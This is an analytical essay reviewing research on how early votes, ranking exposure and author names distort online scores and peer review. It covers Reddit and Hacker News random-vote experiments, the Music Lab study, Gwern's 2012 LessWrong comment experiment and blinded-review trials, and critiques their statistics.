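Five months was long enough to show that later readers didn't undo the random upvotes. Whether such effects should fade in principle depends on how people respond to what they see. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, work this out for sites that display an average rating. In their model, each person has an opinion r but publishes the rating

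R = λ × x + (1 − λ) × r,

where x is the average rating so far and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far that person defers to it. If deference has nothing to do with opinion, the average eventually settles at the mean of people's real opinions, however badly it started. If the two are related, and λ doesn't depend on the rating people see, it settles at

mean of r − (covariance of λ and r) ÷ (1 − mean of λ).

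If the people who like an item defer to the crowd more than the people who dislike it, the covariance is positive and the item ends up with a lower rating than it should have. The effect of the first few ratings still fades, and the lasting error comes from the critics holding to their opinions more firmly.

Early ratings can decide the final result only if the average can settle at more than one value. In the model, this can happen when opinions are polarised. But Kontalexi and colleagues prove that it can't happen if people defer less to an average the further it is from their own view.

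LessWrong adds votes up, so later votes don't dilute an early one as they would in an average. The early vote's points stay in the total, along with those from any extra votes it prompted, unless readers offset them by withholding upvotes or casting downvotes.

Beer ratings show how long a first rating can matter even on sites that display averages. *When Sheep Shop* (Lederrey and West, 2018) looked for herding without altering anyone's ratings. It compared ratings of the same beers on the two main rating sites, using beers that had received a very high first rating on one site and a very low first rating on the other. Comparing each beer with itself helped separate herding from quality, since a good beer would tend to get high first and later ratings without any herding. The second rating was half a standard deviation higher on the site where the beer had started well, and a difference was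 still noticeable after 20 or more ratings.

This method is called a natural experiment, and it works if luck determined which site gave the beer its good start. If users of one site preferred the beer's style, they would rate it higher from the first rating to the last, and the result would look like herding. A similar study of posts published on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum might be feasible, although many people read both sites and could carry their opinions from one to the other.

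### Thinner reasons in Wikipedia elections

In all these studies, researchers saw how people voted but not why. Voters' reasons are partly visible in Wikipedia's elections for administrators, the volunteers with powers such as deleting pages and blocking users. Editors vote publicly over about a week, sign their names and usually add a short explanation. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a manuscript still under peer review, analyses 198,275 of these votes from 4,003 elections held between 2003 and 2013.

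The researchers scored each explanation by computer, using word lists. An explanation scored high if it was confident and specific and pointed to evidence such as a particular edit or policy. It scored low if it deferred to other people with a phrase like "Support per nom" (support for the reasons the nominator gave). The researchers then adjusted the scores for the explanation's length and the direction of the vote, to measure how thin the reasoning was compared with that of similar votes.

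Later voters gave less substantive reasons. The measure rose by 0.33 between the first and last voters in an election, and by 0.45 when the researchers also compared each person's votes with that person's own votes elsewhere. Careless people voting late therefore don't fully explain the pattern. The rise was steeper among editors on the edge of the community than among those at its centre, who still tended to write something substantive late in a long discussion.

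Reasons seemed to thin out because of how much other people had already written. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, a voter's place in the order made almost no difference. They suggest that late voters saw the main points already covered and had little to add. They don't think a one-sided tally was the cause, because reasons thinned out faster in close elections than in landslides, the opposite of what should have happened if people were following the majority.

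That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. Within one election, the amount of earlier text can only grow as more people vote, so it is hard to separate the effect of having more to read from the effect of voting late. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a voter who checked the candidate's record and agreed with an earlier comment from one who checked nothing, since both might write "per above". No one has yet read a sample of the explanations to confirm that the computer scored them sensibly.

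Votes with thin reasons don't seem to have produced bad administrators. Administrators elected with more of these votes were no more likely to lose their powers for misconduct, and they served slightly longer. A large majority may therefore choose a good candidate even if fewer voters examined the candidate than its size suggests. Something similar could be true of a LessWrong post with a high score, but readers would find it harder to tell because LessWrong votes come with no explanation.

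The study is much less informative about whether seeing earlier votes changes how people vote. Each election took place only once, with the tally visible to everyone, and the researchers don't claim to have measured the effect of seeing it. Someone who wrote "per above" might have voted the same way without seeing the earlier votes. To measure the effect, Wikipedia would have to hide the earlier votes from some randomly chosen voters and compare their choices with everyone else's.

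## Random votes on Reddit, and how well Reddit scores track preference

The news site in the 2013 experiment listed comments by time, so a random vote couldn't move a comment up the page. Reddit ranks posts and comments by votes, as LessWrong largely does, so one early vote can change how many people see a post or comment as well as what they think of it. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) describe two experiments in which they cast random votes on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014.

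### The two experiments

Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on Reddit and gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with an equal chance of each. It voted immediately or after a random delay of up to an hour, and read the post's score four days later. The researchers then removed the program's vote from the score, so any difference between the groups came from other people's votes. Another program did the same with comments, picking the newest comment on the post at the top of Reddit's "rising" list.

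The post experiment covered 93,019 posts, split almost evenly between the three groups. For the comment experiment, the paper's table lists 96,486 comments, but its introduction gives 128,316. The difference of 31,830 is exactly the number of downvoted comments in the table, so the introduction's figure probably includes them twice.

The comment groups also differ in size by far more than chance would explain. Equal chances would have put about 32,000 comments in each, but 35,704 got an upvote and only 28,952 got no vote. Glenski and Weninger don't explain the gap. A fault in the random assignment could be harmless, but if comments dropped out of the data for reasons connected with the votes, the groups would no longer be equally good on average. The results for comments therefore deserve somewhat less trust.

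| Compared with no random vote | Random upvote | Random downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score of posts | 11.02% higher | 5.15% lower |
| Average final score of comments | no clear difference | 37.4% lower |
| Chance that a post reaches 2,000 points | 24.6% higher | no clear difference |
| Chance that a comment reaches 2,000 points | little difference | 46.6% lower |

According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, the upvoted posts averaged a bit over 32 points. Posts without a random vote must therefore have averaged about 29, so one random upvote brought in about three more points from other people.

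For posts, a vote cast after an hour had about the same effect on the average as one cast immediately, although the researchers had expected immediate votes to matter most. For comments, an upvote had less effect the longer it was delayed, and the researchers could detect no effect from one cast after an hour.

### Why the statistical tests disagree

Very few posts scored near the average of 29. Half finished with 2 points or fewer, a handful got thousands, and most comments never got a vote. An earlier paper on the posts alone, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger's *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), shows that a random upvote left the median score at 2, while a random downvote lowered it to 1. The 11% gain came mostly from posts that were already scoring above the median.

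This lopsided distribution also explains why the upvoted comments' average score was not significantly higher than that of untouched comments, even though a Mann–Whitney test found a clear difference. That test ranks all the scores and compares the two groups' ranks, ignoring how far apart the scores are.

Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 990 end up with 1 point and 10 with 500, for an average of 5.99. If an early upvote lifts 300 of the 1-point comments to 2 points, the average rises to 6.29. Having one fewer 500-point comment would more than cancel that gain, so we can't distinguish it from luck with a test on averages, but we can with a test on ranks, because 300 comments have moved ahead of the others. Now suppose an early downvote keeps five of the ten 500-point comments at 1 point and does nothing else. The average falls by 42%, but the ranks hardly change. The 37.4% drop for downvoted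 comments could similarly come from a few comments that would otherwise have become very popular.

The researchers also compared the logarithms of the scores, which reduces the influence of very high ones. But zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the researchers had to leave out every comment that finished at zero or below. A downvote is likely to have hurt those comments most.

With so many comments, the tests can also detect very small effects. One test measures the largest gap between the two groups in the share of comments at or below any given score. For upvoted comments, that gap was 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the delay.

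The 24.6% increase in the chance of reaching 2,000 points is less certain than it looks. Glenski and Weninger don't report how many posts reached that score. If 100 of the untouched posts did, the increase amounts to about 25 posts, and luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

They also looked for effects on each subreddit, as Reddit calls its topic boards. Among the 500 largest in their sample, random upvotes had a significant effect on 22% and random downvotes on 21.6%. The votes may have affected the other boards too, because the sample contained at most 186 posts per board on average, split among three groups, which is too few to detect an 11% change in such erratic scores.

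### Why downvotes lasted on Reddit

On the news site, Muchnik and colleagues found that a random upvote raised final ratings by 25%, while readers corrected the random downvotes. On Reddit, the effect of random downvotes lasted, for reasons the 2015 paper called unclear. A year later, Glenski and Weninger attributed the gain for upvoted posts largely to exposure. Most votes on Reddit are upvotes, so a post that more people see will usually gain points.

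Reddit's ranking formula at the time made this plausible. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the version used within a subreddit:

ranking value = log(upvotes − downvotes) − age in minutes ÷ 750.

If the logarithm is to base 10, going from 1 point to 2 raises a post as much as being almost four hours newer, while going from 100 points to 101 raises it only as much as being about three minutes newer. An early vote therefore affects a post's position much more than a later one does.

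Stoddard also measured the effect of exposure without casting any votes. He compared articles that entered Hacker News's main ranking within half an hour of submission with exactly 3 upvotes. The page an article started on depended on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 points, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third. They all had the same number of early votes, so most of that gap must come from the number of readers.

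More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026) recorded Reddit's r/popular feed every two minutes for 11 months. They matched posts that climbed the feed with posts that didn't, using features such as age and earlier activity, and found that the posts that climbed later received more comments. Matching provides weaker evidence than assigning positions at random, but far better evidence than a plain correlation.

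Exposure might also explain the results for comments. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments on a post by default, and the comments in the experiment probably started among them. An upvote could then do little for a comment that was already visible, while a downvote in a long thread could remove it from view. This explanation fits the results, but Glenski and Weninger couldn't check it because they didn't record where each comment stood on the page.

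Another possible reason is that Reddit users mostly don't know each other, whereas on the news site people's friends tended to counter negative votes. More than 99.9% of the Reddit comments the researchers examined replied to someone the writer had never replied to before. Reddit users also have a general habit of upvoting, so that habit can't be the whole reason for the corrections on the news site. But the sites differ both in how they rank comments and in whether users have friends there, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

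Friends' early votes can also help a post. Glenski and Weninger describe an extreme case on Digg, an older news site, where posts needed those votes to reach other users, so only users with many friends could hope to make the front page.

An upvote had a smaller effect on Reddit than on the news site. Reddit posts gained 11%, compared with 25% on the news site, and the average Reddit comment gained nothing measurable. This is surprising because ranking by score should add to the effect of herding. Perhaps most new Reddit posts disappear before anyone notices the extra point. If so, the effect could be larger on a site like LessWrong, where fewer posts compete for attention.

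### Songs in separate worlds

Herding and exposure can both distort a score without making it useless. Ideally, one would measure their effect by running the same site several times with the same posts and checking whether the same ones score highest each time. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with music in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

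The researchers built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly young Americans. Visitors could play a song, rate it and then download it. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people. Visitors saw download counts only from their own world, and these counts started at zero. The researchers measured each song's independent appeal by its share of downloads among the people who saw no counts.

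In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, the visitors who could see the download counts also saw the most downloaded songs at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that with the songs in random order, visitors had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song in their world and a 7% chance of playing an average one. With the songs sorted, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

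Downloads also became more concentrated. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every song has the same share and approaches 1 when one song has all the downloads. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the unsorted worlds and from 0.45 to 0.56 across the sorted ones. The average difference in a song's share between two worlds also rose by about 50%, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Sorting may not account for all of the change, because the participants also differed between the two experiments (36% were women in the first and 74% in the second).

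The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. Appeal still mattered a lot over many repetitions. When the researchers averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds, the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. A post on a real site goes through this process only once, so its results can't be averaged in this way.

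The counts seem to have affected which songs people tried more than what they thought of them. Stoddard cites a later analysis of the same data, which found that the counts changed which songs people played but not how likely they were to download a song once they had played it. Taylor found that earlier votes on the news site did change readers' opinions. People keep the songs they download, so they have a reason to follow their own taste, whereas an upvote commits them to nothing.

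Results also seemed to vary less between worlds when people tried more songs. Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants, who played an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 for the earlier visitors. They suspect that this gave every song enough plays for the good ones to get noticed. A small forum whose regulars read most of what is posted should benefit in the same way.

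Participants in Music Lab had never heard of the bands, so chance determined which songs got the first downloads. On LessWrong, the first votes may come disproportionately from an author's subscribers. Over 50 posts, an author's good and bad luck should roughly even out, but such an advantage in early votes would help every post and add up in the author's karma.

### Guessing which image won

Stoddard tried to estimate how well scores track quality on working sites. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if every article had the same number of readers and nobody could see the votes. He collected data from Reddit and Hacker News every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014, and fitted a model in which

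expected votes in ten minutes = exp(position + quality + a × age + b × log(score)).

The position term captures exposure and the score term captures herding, so the quality term should reflect what readers thought of the article itself. The correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on the five subreddits. Stoddard had expected a weaker relationship. When he tested the method on the Music Lab data, it did quite well at predicting the songs' relative popularity among people who saw no counts. But on two of the subreddits, he had to drop the score term because it led to absurd estimates of how many people looked at each position. Any herding there could have ended up in the quality estimates.

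He later helped to run a more direct test, an online game in which people judged Reddit images without seeing their scores (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018, *GuessTheKarma*). Players saw two images from the same subreddit, with their titles, chose the one they preferred, and guessed which had received more votes. The 2,660 people who played over about a week in 2017 made 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

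In 68% of the pairs (±4.6 points), most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score. Chance agreement would be 50%. When one image came from the top 5% of its subreddit and the other from the bottom half, the figure was almost 90%.

The 68% figure probably understates how informative scores are. Most of the pairs had fairly similar scores, and the researchers left out pairs in which both images scored below their subreddit's top quarter, partly because players in early tests found low-scoring pairs too hard. The majority of the sampled players could also differ from the majority of all potential players. If 55% of all potential players preferred one image, a sample of 50 would still favour the other about a fifth of the time. When the players largely agreed, Reddit's scores matched the majority about 75% of the time.

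The figure of almost 90% is also somewhat uncertain because it is based on few pairs. Many players came from a board about web games and may have had different tastes from the original voters, who had sometimes voted years earlier.

A single player's preference matched the Reddit score only 54% of the time, much less often than the majority's preference did. People's tastes in pictures differ, and a score can at best reflect what most voters liked.

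Scores were also more accurate on smaller subreddits. The eight studied had from about 36,000 to 18.4 million subscribers, and Glenski and colleagues suggest that on the larger ones more posts get crowded out before anyone sees them. This would suggest that scores are more accurate on a small site like LessWrong, but eight subreddits are too few to establish a trend.

### Large gaps and small gaps

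A simple model shows why a large gap in scores is so much more informative than a small one. Suppose that a post's score, measured on a logarithmic scale, is the sum of its quality and its luck, and that both follow a bell curve. Let c be the correlation between score and quality. If two posts' scores are d standard deviations apart, the probability that the higher-scoring post is the better one is

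Φ(d × c ÷ √(2 × (1 − c²))),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table uses the lowest and highest of Stoddard's correlations for Reddit and Hacker News, and the 0.63 he found for Reddit's picture board.

| Gap between the scores | c = 0.54 | c = 0.63 | c = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 55% | 56% | 59% |
| 1 standard deviation | 67% | 72% | 83% |
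| 2 standard deviations | 82% | 87% | 97% |

At the smallest gap, the correlation hardly matters, and a reader who trusts the score does little better than a coin toss even on the site with the most reliable scores. The model comes fairly close to the GuessTheKarma results. An image in the top 5% and one in the bottom half are about 2.9 standard deviations apart on average. At that gap, the middle column's correlation gives 95%, a little above the figure from the players' choices.

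On LessWrong, a post with 200 points is therefore probably better liked than one with 20, even if herding and exposure raised its score. The order of two posts with 109 and 101 points doesn't mean much, and the automatic vote of an author with 10,000 karma is enough to put one above the other. The model also treats luck as random. If established authors regularly get more early votes, that advantage accounts for part of the gap between their posts and a newcomer's, even when the gap is large.

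Glenski and colleagues found that differences within the top quarter of scores were not meaningful, so they suggested that sites might stop showing the scores of neighbouring posts and partly randomise their order. Random ordering would give more exposure to some posts that earlier votes had ranked low, but it would also show readers more posts that they don't like.

### Posts that nobody judged

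Stoddard's correlations cover only posts that got some attention. About 5,000 articles appeared on Hacker News while he was collecting data, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The others got too few votes for him to estimate their quality. A low score on such a post may mean that readers disliked it, or just that hardly anyone saw it.

Reposting partly makes up for this on Reddit. Stoddard cites a study by Eric Gilbert, who found that more than half of the site's popular images had been posted before and attracted little notice. Stoddard found a similar pattern with videos. Of the videos with over a million YouTube views that eventually did well on Reddit's video board, only 59% did well the first time someone posted them.

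An essay on AI alignment doesn't get a second chance as easily, since few authors would post the same text three times. LessWrong's recommendation service brings back old posts, but it relies on clicks and votes, which an essay that nobody opened doesn't have.

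## A randomized test on LessWrong itself in 2012

The evidence on early votes so far comes from other websites. The only known randomized test on LessWrong is a small one from 2012, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes in *LW anchoring experiment*. It began with a chat among users that February. One of them, Grognor, had been reading the site's highest-scoring posts and noticed that an unusually large share had a first comment starting with "upvoted". Grognor suspected that these comments led other readers to upvote. Someone else replied that a post good enough to make people announce their upvotes would have scored well anyway. Gwern decided to test Grognor's suspicion with an experiment randomized by coin flip.

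### A second account and a coin

The same day, Gwern registered a second account, Rhwawn, and made some ordinary comments and votes with it so that it would look genuine. From then on, Rhwawn commented on every post Gwern published. The comment began with "Upvoted" if the coin came up heads or "Downvoted" if it came up tails, followed by a stock reason such as "not at all obvious" or "rather obvious". Gwern recorded the post's score 30 days later.

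To get more posts, Gwern invited the eight other people who had posted most often recently to take part, and gave those who replied the account's password so they could do the same. Gwern planned to continue for a year but lost interest by September, partly because keeping up Rhwawn's cover had become a chore.

The Rhwawn account claimed to have voted on the posts but never did, so the scores started out the same and readers saw only a stranger's claim. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* wrongly describes random upvotes and downvotes with a comment attached, and it also wrongly counts all eight invited authors as participants. The first mistake matters more because, if Rhwawn had voted, the experiment would have tested how readers respond to a changed score, and 2 points of any gap between the groups would have come from Rhwawn's own votes.

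That makes it an indirect test of herding. Comments appear below the post, so they don't affect anyone who votes before scrolling down. One participant in the original chat sometimes felt pulled to upvote what others had upvoted, but usually decided how to vote before reading the comments.

The authors flipped their own coins, which could have biased the test if some of them got tails and then decided not to post the negative comment on their own work. Kaj Sotala, one of the volunteers, admitted forgetting about the comments after the beginning, but forgetting to flip the coin only shrinks the sample. Nine of the 17 posts received the negative comment, so there is no sign that authors avoided it.

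### Seventeen posts

| First comment | Scores after a month | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Upvoted" (8 posts) | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62, 120 | 44 | 35.5 |
| "Upvoted", without the top post | 10, 19, 20, 22, 49, 50, 62 | 33.1 | 22 |
| "Downvoted" (9 posts) | 9, 11, 11, 16, 19, 20, 23, 33, 45 | 20.8 | 19 |

Posts with a positive comment scored more than twice as much on average, but much of that gap comes from one post with 120 points. Scott Alexander, already one of the site's most popular writers, wrote it under the name Yvain, and it might well have scored about as high with a negative comment. With so few posts, a single coin flip moved one group's mean by 11 points. Splitting each author's posts evenly between positive and negative comments would have helped.

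Without that post, the means are 12.4 points apart and the medians only 3. The rank-based Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.11 with all 17 posts and p = 0.20 without the top one. If the comments made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine with all the posts and one time in five without the top one.

Gwern also fitted a Bayesian model. The software crashed when the top post was missing, so Gwern replaced its score with 33, the mean of the other seven. The model estimated a gap of 12.5 points, with a 95% interval from −7 to 32 and a 9% probability that posts with the negative comment did better. Replacing the score with its group's mean makes that group's scores look slightly more consistent than they were, so the true uncertainty is a little larger.

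Gwern announced the results in the LessWrong post *LW anchoring experiment* (2013), where a commenter suggested analysing the scores on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, with the top post included, posts with a positive comment scored about 1.8 times as much as the others (95% interval 0.9 to 3.7). The data are therefore consistent with no effect, with the 25% increase that Muchnik and colleagues found on the news site, and with a tripling.

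### The Poisson model's tiny p-values

One of Gwern's analyses seems to give a much firmer answer. It treats each post's score as a draw from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, with

expected score = exp(3.03 + 0.75 × c),

where c is 1 for a positive comment and 0 for a negative one. This reproduces the two means, since exp(3.03) is about 21 and exp(0.75) is about 2.1. The p-value for the effect of the comment is below 2 in 10 quadrillion. Without the top post it is still about 2 in a million.

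These p-values are far too small because points on the same post are not independent. Everyone who votes on a post has read the same text, and a good post will get upvotes from most of them. The Poisson model in effect treats the 539 points as separate pieces of evidence, but the coin was flipped only 17 times.

The model fits badly because the scores are too spread out. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so scores averaging 20.8 should have a standard deviation of 4.6. Scores in the negative group varied more than twice as much. One of its nine posts reached 45 points, which would happen about three times in a million posts under the model.

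The usual remedy is to estimate the extra spread from the data and widen the margins of error to match. This raises the p-value to about 0.06 with all the posts and 0.13 without the top one, close to the rank test's results. Gwern didn't make this correction, but still concluded only that there may or may not be an effect.

### How many posts it would have taken

For two groups of equal size, the number of posts needed in each is roughly

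16 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)².

In Gwern's Bayesian model, the standard deviation was about 13 points in the negative group and 22 in the positive one, or near 18 overall. With that spread, an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 12.5 points at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 35 posts per group. A 25% effect on a mean of 21 is only about 5 points, and detecting it would require roughly 200 per group. Analysing the logarithms of the scores would reduce that to about 145, still far more than Gwern had.

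With seven posts in one group and nine in the other, the experiment had about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 12.5-point gap and less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a 5-point gap. The observed gap had to be almost 20 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 25%, or about 5 points, the experiment could have detected it only by overstating it nearly fourfold.

Gwern saw that the sample was too small for the usual significance threshold but still treated the rank test's p-values as evidence of an effect. That is fair, but the evidence is weak. With the top post excluded and a standard deviation of 18, a gap of 12.4 points is only about 1.9 times as likely if the positive comment raises scores by 25% as if the comments have no effect. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now give the 25% effect a probability of about 65%.

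*LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* also treats the result as evidence against very strong herding, in which most voters follow the existing score. The result is weak evidence against that too, because the intervals include a doubling of the score and Rhwawn didn't change the score readers saw.

The experiment also had no group of posts without a comment from Rhwawn, so the gap, if real, could mean that praise raised scores, criticism lowered them, or both. One person in the original chat pointed out that any comment about voting could also remind people to vote. Since most posts in the experiment were evidently well liked, such reminders would raise scores in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

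### How readers treated the comments

Readers' reactions to the comments themselves were much clearer. Gwern estimated that the negative comments averaged −6.4 points and the positive ones −0.3. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.9 to 10.4 points, but this model also assumes that scores follow a bell curve and uses the same 17 posts.

Gwern took this as a sign that LessWrong's reputation for hostility was overblown, since its users penalized lazy criticism but not lazy praise. Vladimir Nesov, another regular, had noticed that people tend to vote silly but friendly comments back up to 0. He considered this a dangerous weakness because it mildly rewards people who conform without thinking well. Another user argued that simple agreement is useful evidence when it comes from a respected member but noise when it comes from an unknown account. Even so, this user warned, rewarding agreement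 from respected members could lead them to form cliques and praise each other. Rhwawn was an unknown account, so the experiment couldn't test whether praise from a known member carries more weight.

Nesov also thought the stock reasons were so nonsensical that readers would see the comments as insane before they saw them as positive or negative. He would have preferred no reasons or carefully argued ones. Gwern replied that readers would downvote a bare "Downvoted" until the site hid it, and that the quality of careful reasons would vary from post to post with the experimenter's knowledge of the subject.

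The compromise may not have worked for the negative comments. Their average score was −6.4, so some were probably hidden from many readers. Readers who did see one also saw that others had downvoted it, which could have made the post look better. The experiment may therefore have compared mild praise with something weaker than disapproval.

### Real votes on Hacker News

Gwern cast real votes in a second experiment, on Hacker News in 2014. New links there start on a separate page that few people read, and those that get enough votes move to the front page. Gwern had noticed that links upvoted on the new-links page seemed to reach the front page suspiciously often.

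In each session, Gwern took the five newest links and flipped a coin for each to decide whether to upvote it. Sessions were at least three hours apart. Gwern upvoted 132 links and left 161 alone, then compared the two groups' final scores after subtracting the experimental vote.

Of the upvoted links, 35 (27%) finished with more than 10 points, Gwern's rough test for whether a link had spent some time on the front page. Only 24 of the others (15%) passed 10 points. The upvote about doubled the odds of doing so (95% interval 1.2 to 3.7 times, p = 0.015). Gwern gave the change as 16% to 36%, but the 36% comes from misreading the odds, 35 to 97, as a percentage. Upvoted links averaged 21.8 points and the rest averaged 16.3.

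This is moderately good evidence that one vote can decide whether a new link finds an audience. A rank test on all the scores gives only p = 0.10, since most links stayed at 1 or 2 points whatever Gwern did. Gwern also looked at the results partway through, found them weaker than hoped, and added about 100 links. Looking twice makes a false positive more likely, but the front-page result is still significant under a common correction that lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.03.

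The extra readers probably account for most of the effect. Hacker News cancels the submitter's own vote, so a new link has a ranking value of zero, and the first vote from anyone else lifts it above all the others at zero. The first outside vote has no such role on LessWrong. Gwern also chose the newest links because an upvote should help them most, so the average link on the page would gain less.

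### No later test

No later randomized test of votes on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum seems to have been published. The 2026 post about social signals cites no LessWrong test except Gwern's.

Users have suggested more randomized tests. In one LessWrong thread, a user was tempted to write a script that would vote on new items at random, and another said they would support a ban for doing so. An Effective Altruism Forum user proposed that the site itself cast the random votes. Someone replied that the experiment was interesting but doubted that voting cascades had much influence there. When a commenter on *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* asked for a randomized trial of its proposed interface, someone replied that A/B tests on social platforms are difficult and that they had learned basically nothing useful from hundreds of hours of them.

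Random votes on posts would be simpler to test than an interface, because the software could assign each post to a group and record its score a month later. The test could also cover heavy votes and authors whose posts start at 9 points, which Gwern's experiment couldn't because every vote in 2012 was worth one point.

Detecting a 25% effect would take 400 posts if scores vary as much relative to their mean as they did in 2012, and LessWrong had nearly twice that many posts in November 2025 alone. Weighted votes may well have made scores vary more, which would raise the number needed. Testing whether an early vote helps established authors more than newcomers would take longer, since it means comparing two effects, each measured on half the posts. If the two effects differed by 25 percentage points, detecting the difference would take about four times as many posts, or 1,600, a little over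 two months' worth at November's rate.

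## Judging the same work with the author's name shown and hidden

Random votes show how readers respond to a score, but not to an author. The best experiments that change the name on the same text come from peer review, in which researchers advise a journal or conference on whether to accept other people's work. Reviewers see the authors' names in single-blind review but not in double-blind review.

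Unlike forum readers, reviewers see no running score, so herding can't affect their first opinion. They also have to write a report, whereas a LessWrong user can vote after reading a paragraph. An author's name might well influence hasty voters more than careful reviewers.

### A Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author

Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith's work had been cited about 54,000 times and Inoua's 42 times. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent the finance paper to reviewers for a finance journal with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or neither. Smith and Inoua had agreed to this and helped write up the study. They hadn't posted or presented the finance paper anywhere, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

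The journal invited 3,299 researchers and received 534 reports. In three of the five groups, the invitation named nobody, and reviewers saw a name, if there was one, only on the manuscript. The name therefore couldn't affect who agreed to review. These are the recommendations from those three groups:

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
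| Inoua | 101 | 65.3% | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.5% | 18.6% | 58.8% |

Suppose a journal asks two reviewers and drops the paper if either recommends rejection. At these rates, the paper would pass 12% of the time under Inoua's name, 27% with no name and 60% under Smith's.

Reviewers also answered six standard questions about the manuscript, and Smith's name raised the ratings on all of them. One was whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which reviewers could see for themselves. Huber and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to everything connected with it. They doubt that reviewers were trying to please Smith, because he would never learn who they were.

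In the other two groups, the invitation named Smith or Inoua from the start. This is closer to a forum, where people see who wrote a post before they open it. Of those who answered, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The small difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

People who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it judged it more favorably. They recommended rejection 51.8% of the time, not much more often than reviewers who saw no name. Newcomers to a forum may benefit in the same way if the people who open a stranger's post are those most interested in its subject.

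Smith still did far better than Inoua, because more people agreed to review the paper under his name and more of those reviewers approved of it. If everyone who agreed had sent a report, there would have been about 20 recommendations of acceptance or minor revision for every 100 people who answered an invitation with Smith's name, and about 5 with Inoua's.

Huber and colleagues used only one paper in one field, and the contrast between its authors was extreme. They also point out that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith light-skinned, so racial bias could have contributed. The experiment also doesn't show which reviewers judged the paper correctly. Smith, a Nobel laureate, really had helped write it, so the reviewers who saw his name had accurate information that the others lacked.

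### Famous authors at a computer science conference

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested the effect of more ordinary fame across many papers. They randomly split the 242 reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two halves and showed authors' names to only one. Each of 500 papers was assigned to two reviewers from each half, though 47 papers received only three reviews. They counted an author as famous if he or she had at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 publications overall. Fifty-seven people met this standard, and 81 of the papers had at least one of them as an author.

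Tomkins and colleagues then modelled the odds that a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance:

odds = exp(−1.83 + 0.80 × quality + 0.49 × famous author + 0.46 × top university + 0.74 × top company + smaller terms).

Quality is the average assessment by the reviewers who didn't see the names, measured in standard deviations. Each of the other terms is 1 if its description fits the paper and 0 if it doesn't. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by exp(0.49), or 1.63 (95% interval 1.05 to 2.5). For a paper of average quality with none of the other traits, that raised the chance of a positive review from 14% to 21%.

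In Huber's experiment, showing Smith's name rather than no name multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 4.6. Established LessWrong authors are probably more like the 57 famous conference authors than like Smith, so the smaller figure for those authors is the better guide.

Even 1.63 may be too high. *The role of author identities in peer review* (2023) notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the study's design and methods. One weakness is the measure of quality. Two reviewers who didn't see the names agreed only loosely about the same paper, with a correlation r of 0.38. Averaging their assessments and adjusting for the result leaves roughly

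(1 − r) ÷ (1 + r) = 45%

of any real difference in quality unaccounted for. If famous authors write better papers, the model credits some of that to their fame. Their papers would have to be about three quarters of a standard deviation better to explain the whole effect this way. That's a large gap, but a smaller one could explain part of it.

The reviewers also chose which papers to bid for. Those who saw names bid for 19.9 papers on average, compared with 24.9 for those who didn't, and were more likely to bid for papers from top universities and companies. A well-known author's paper may therefore have reached reviewers who already liked that author's work. This makes it harder to isolate how a name changes judgement, but forum readers also choose posts partly by author.

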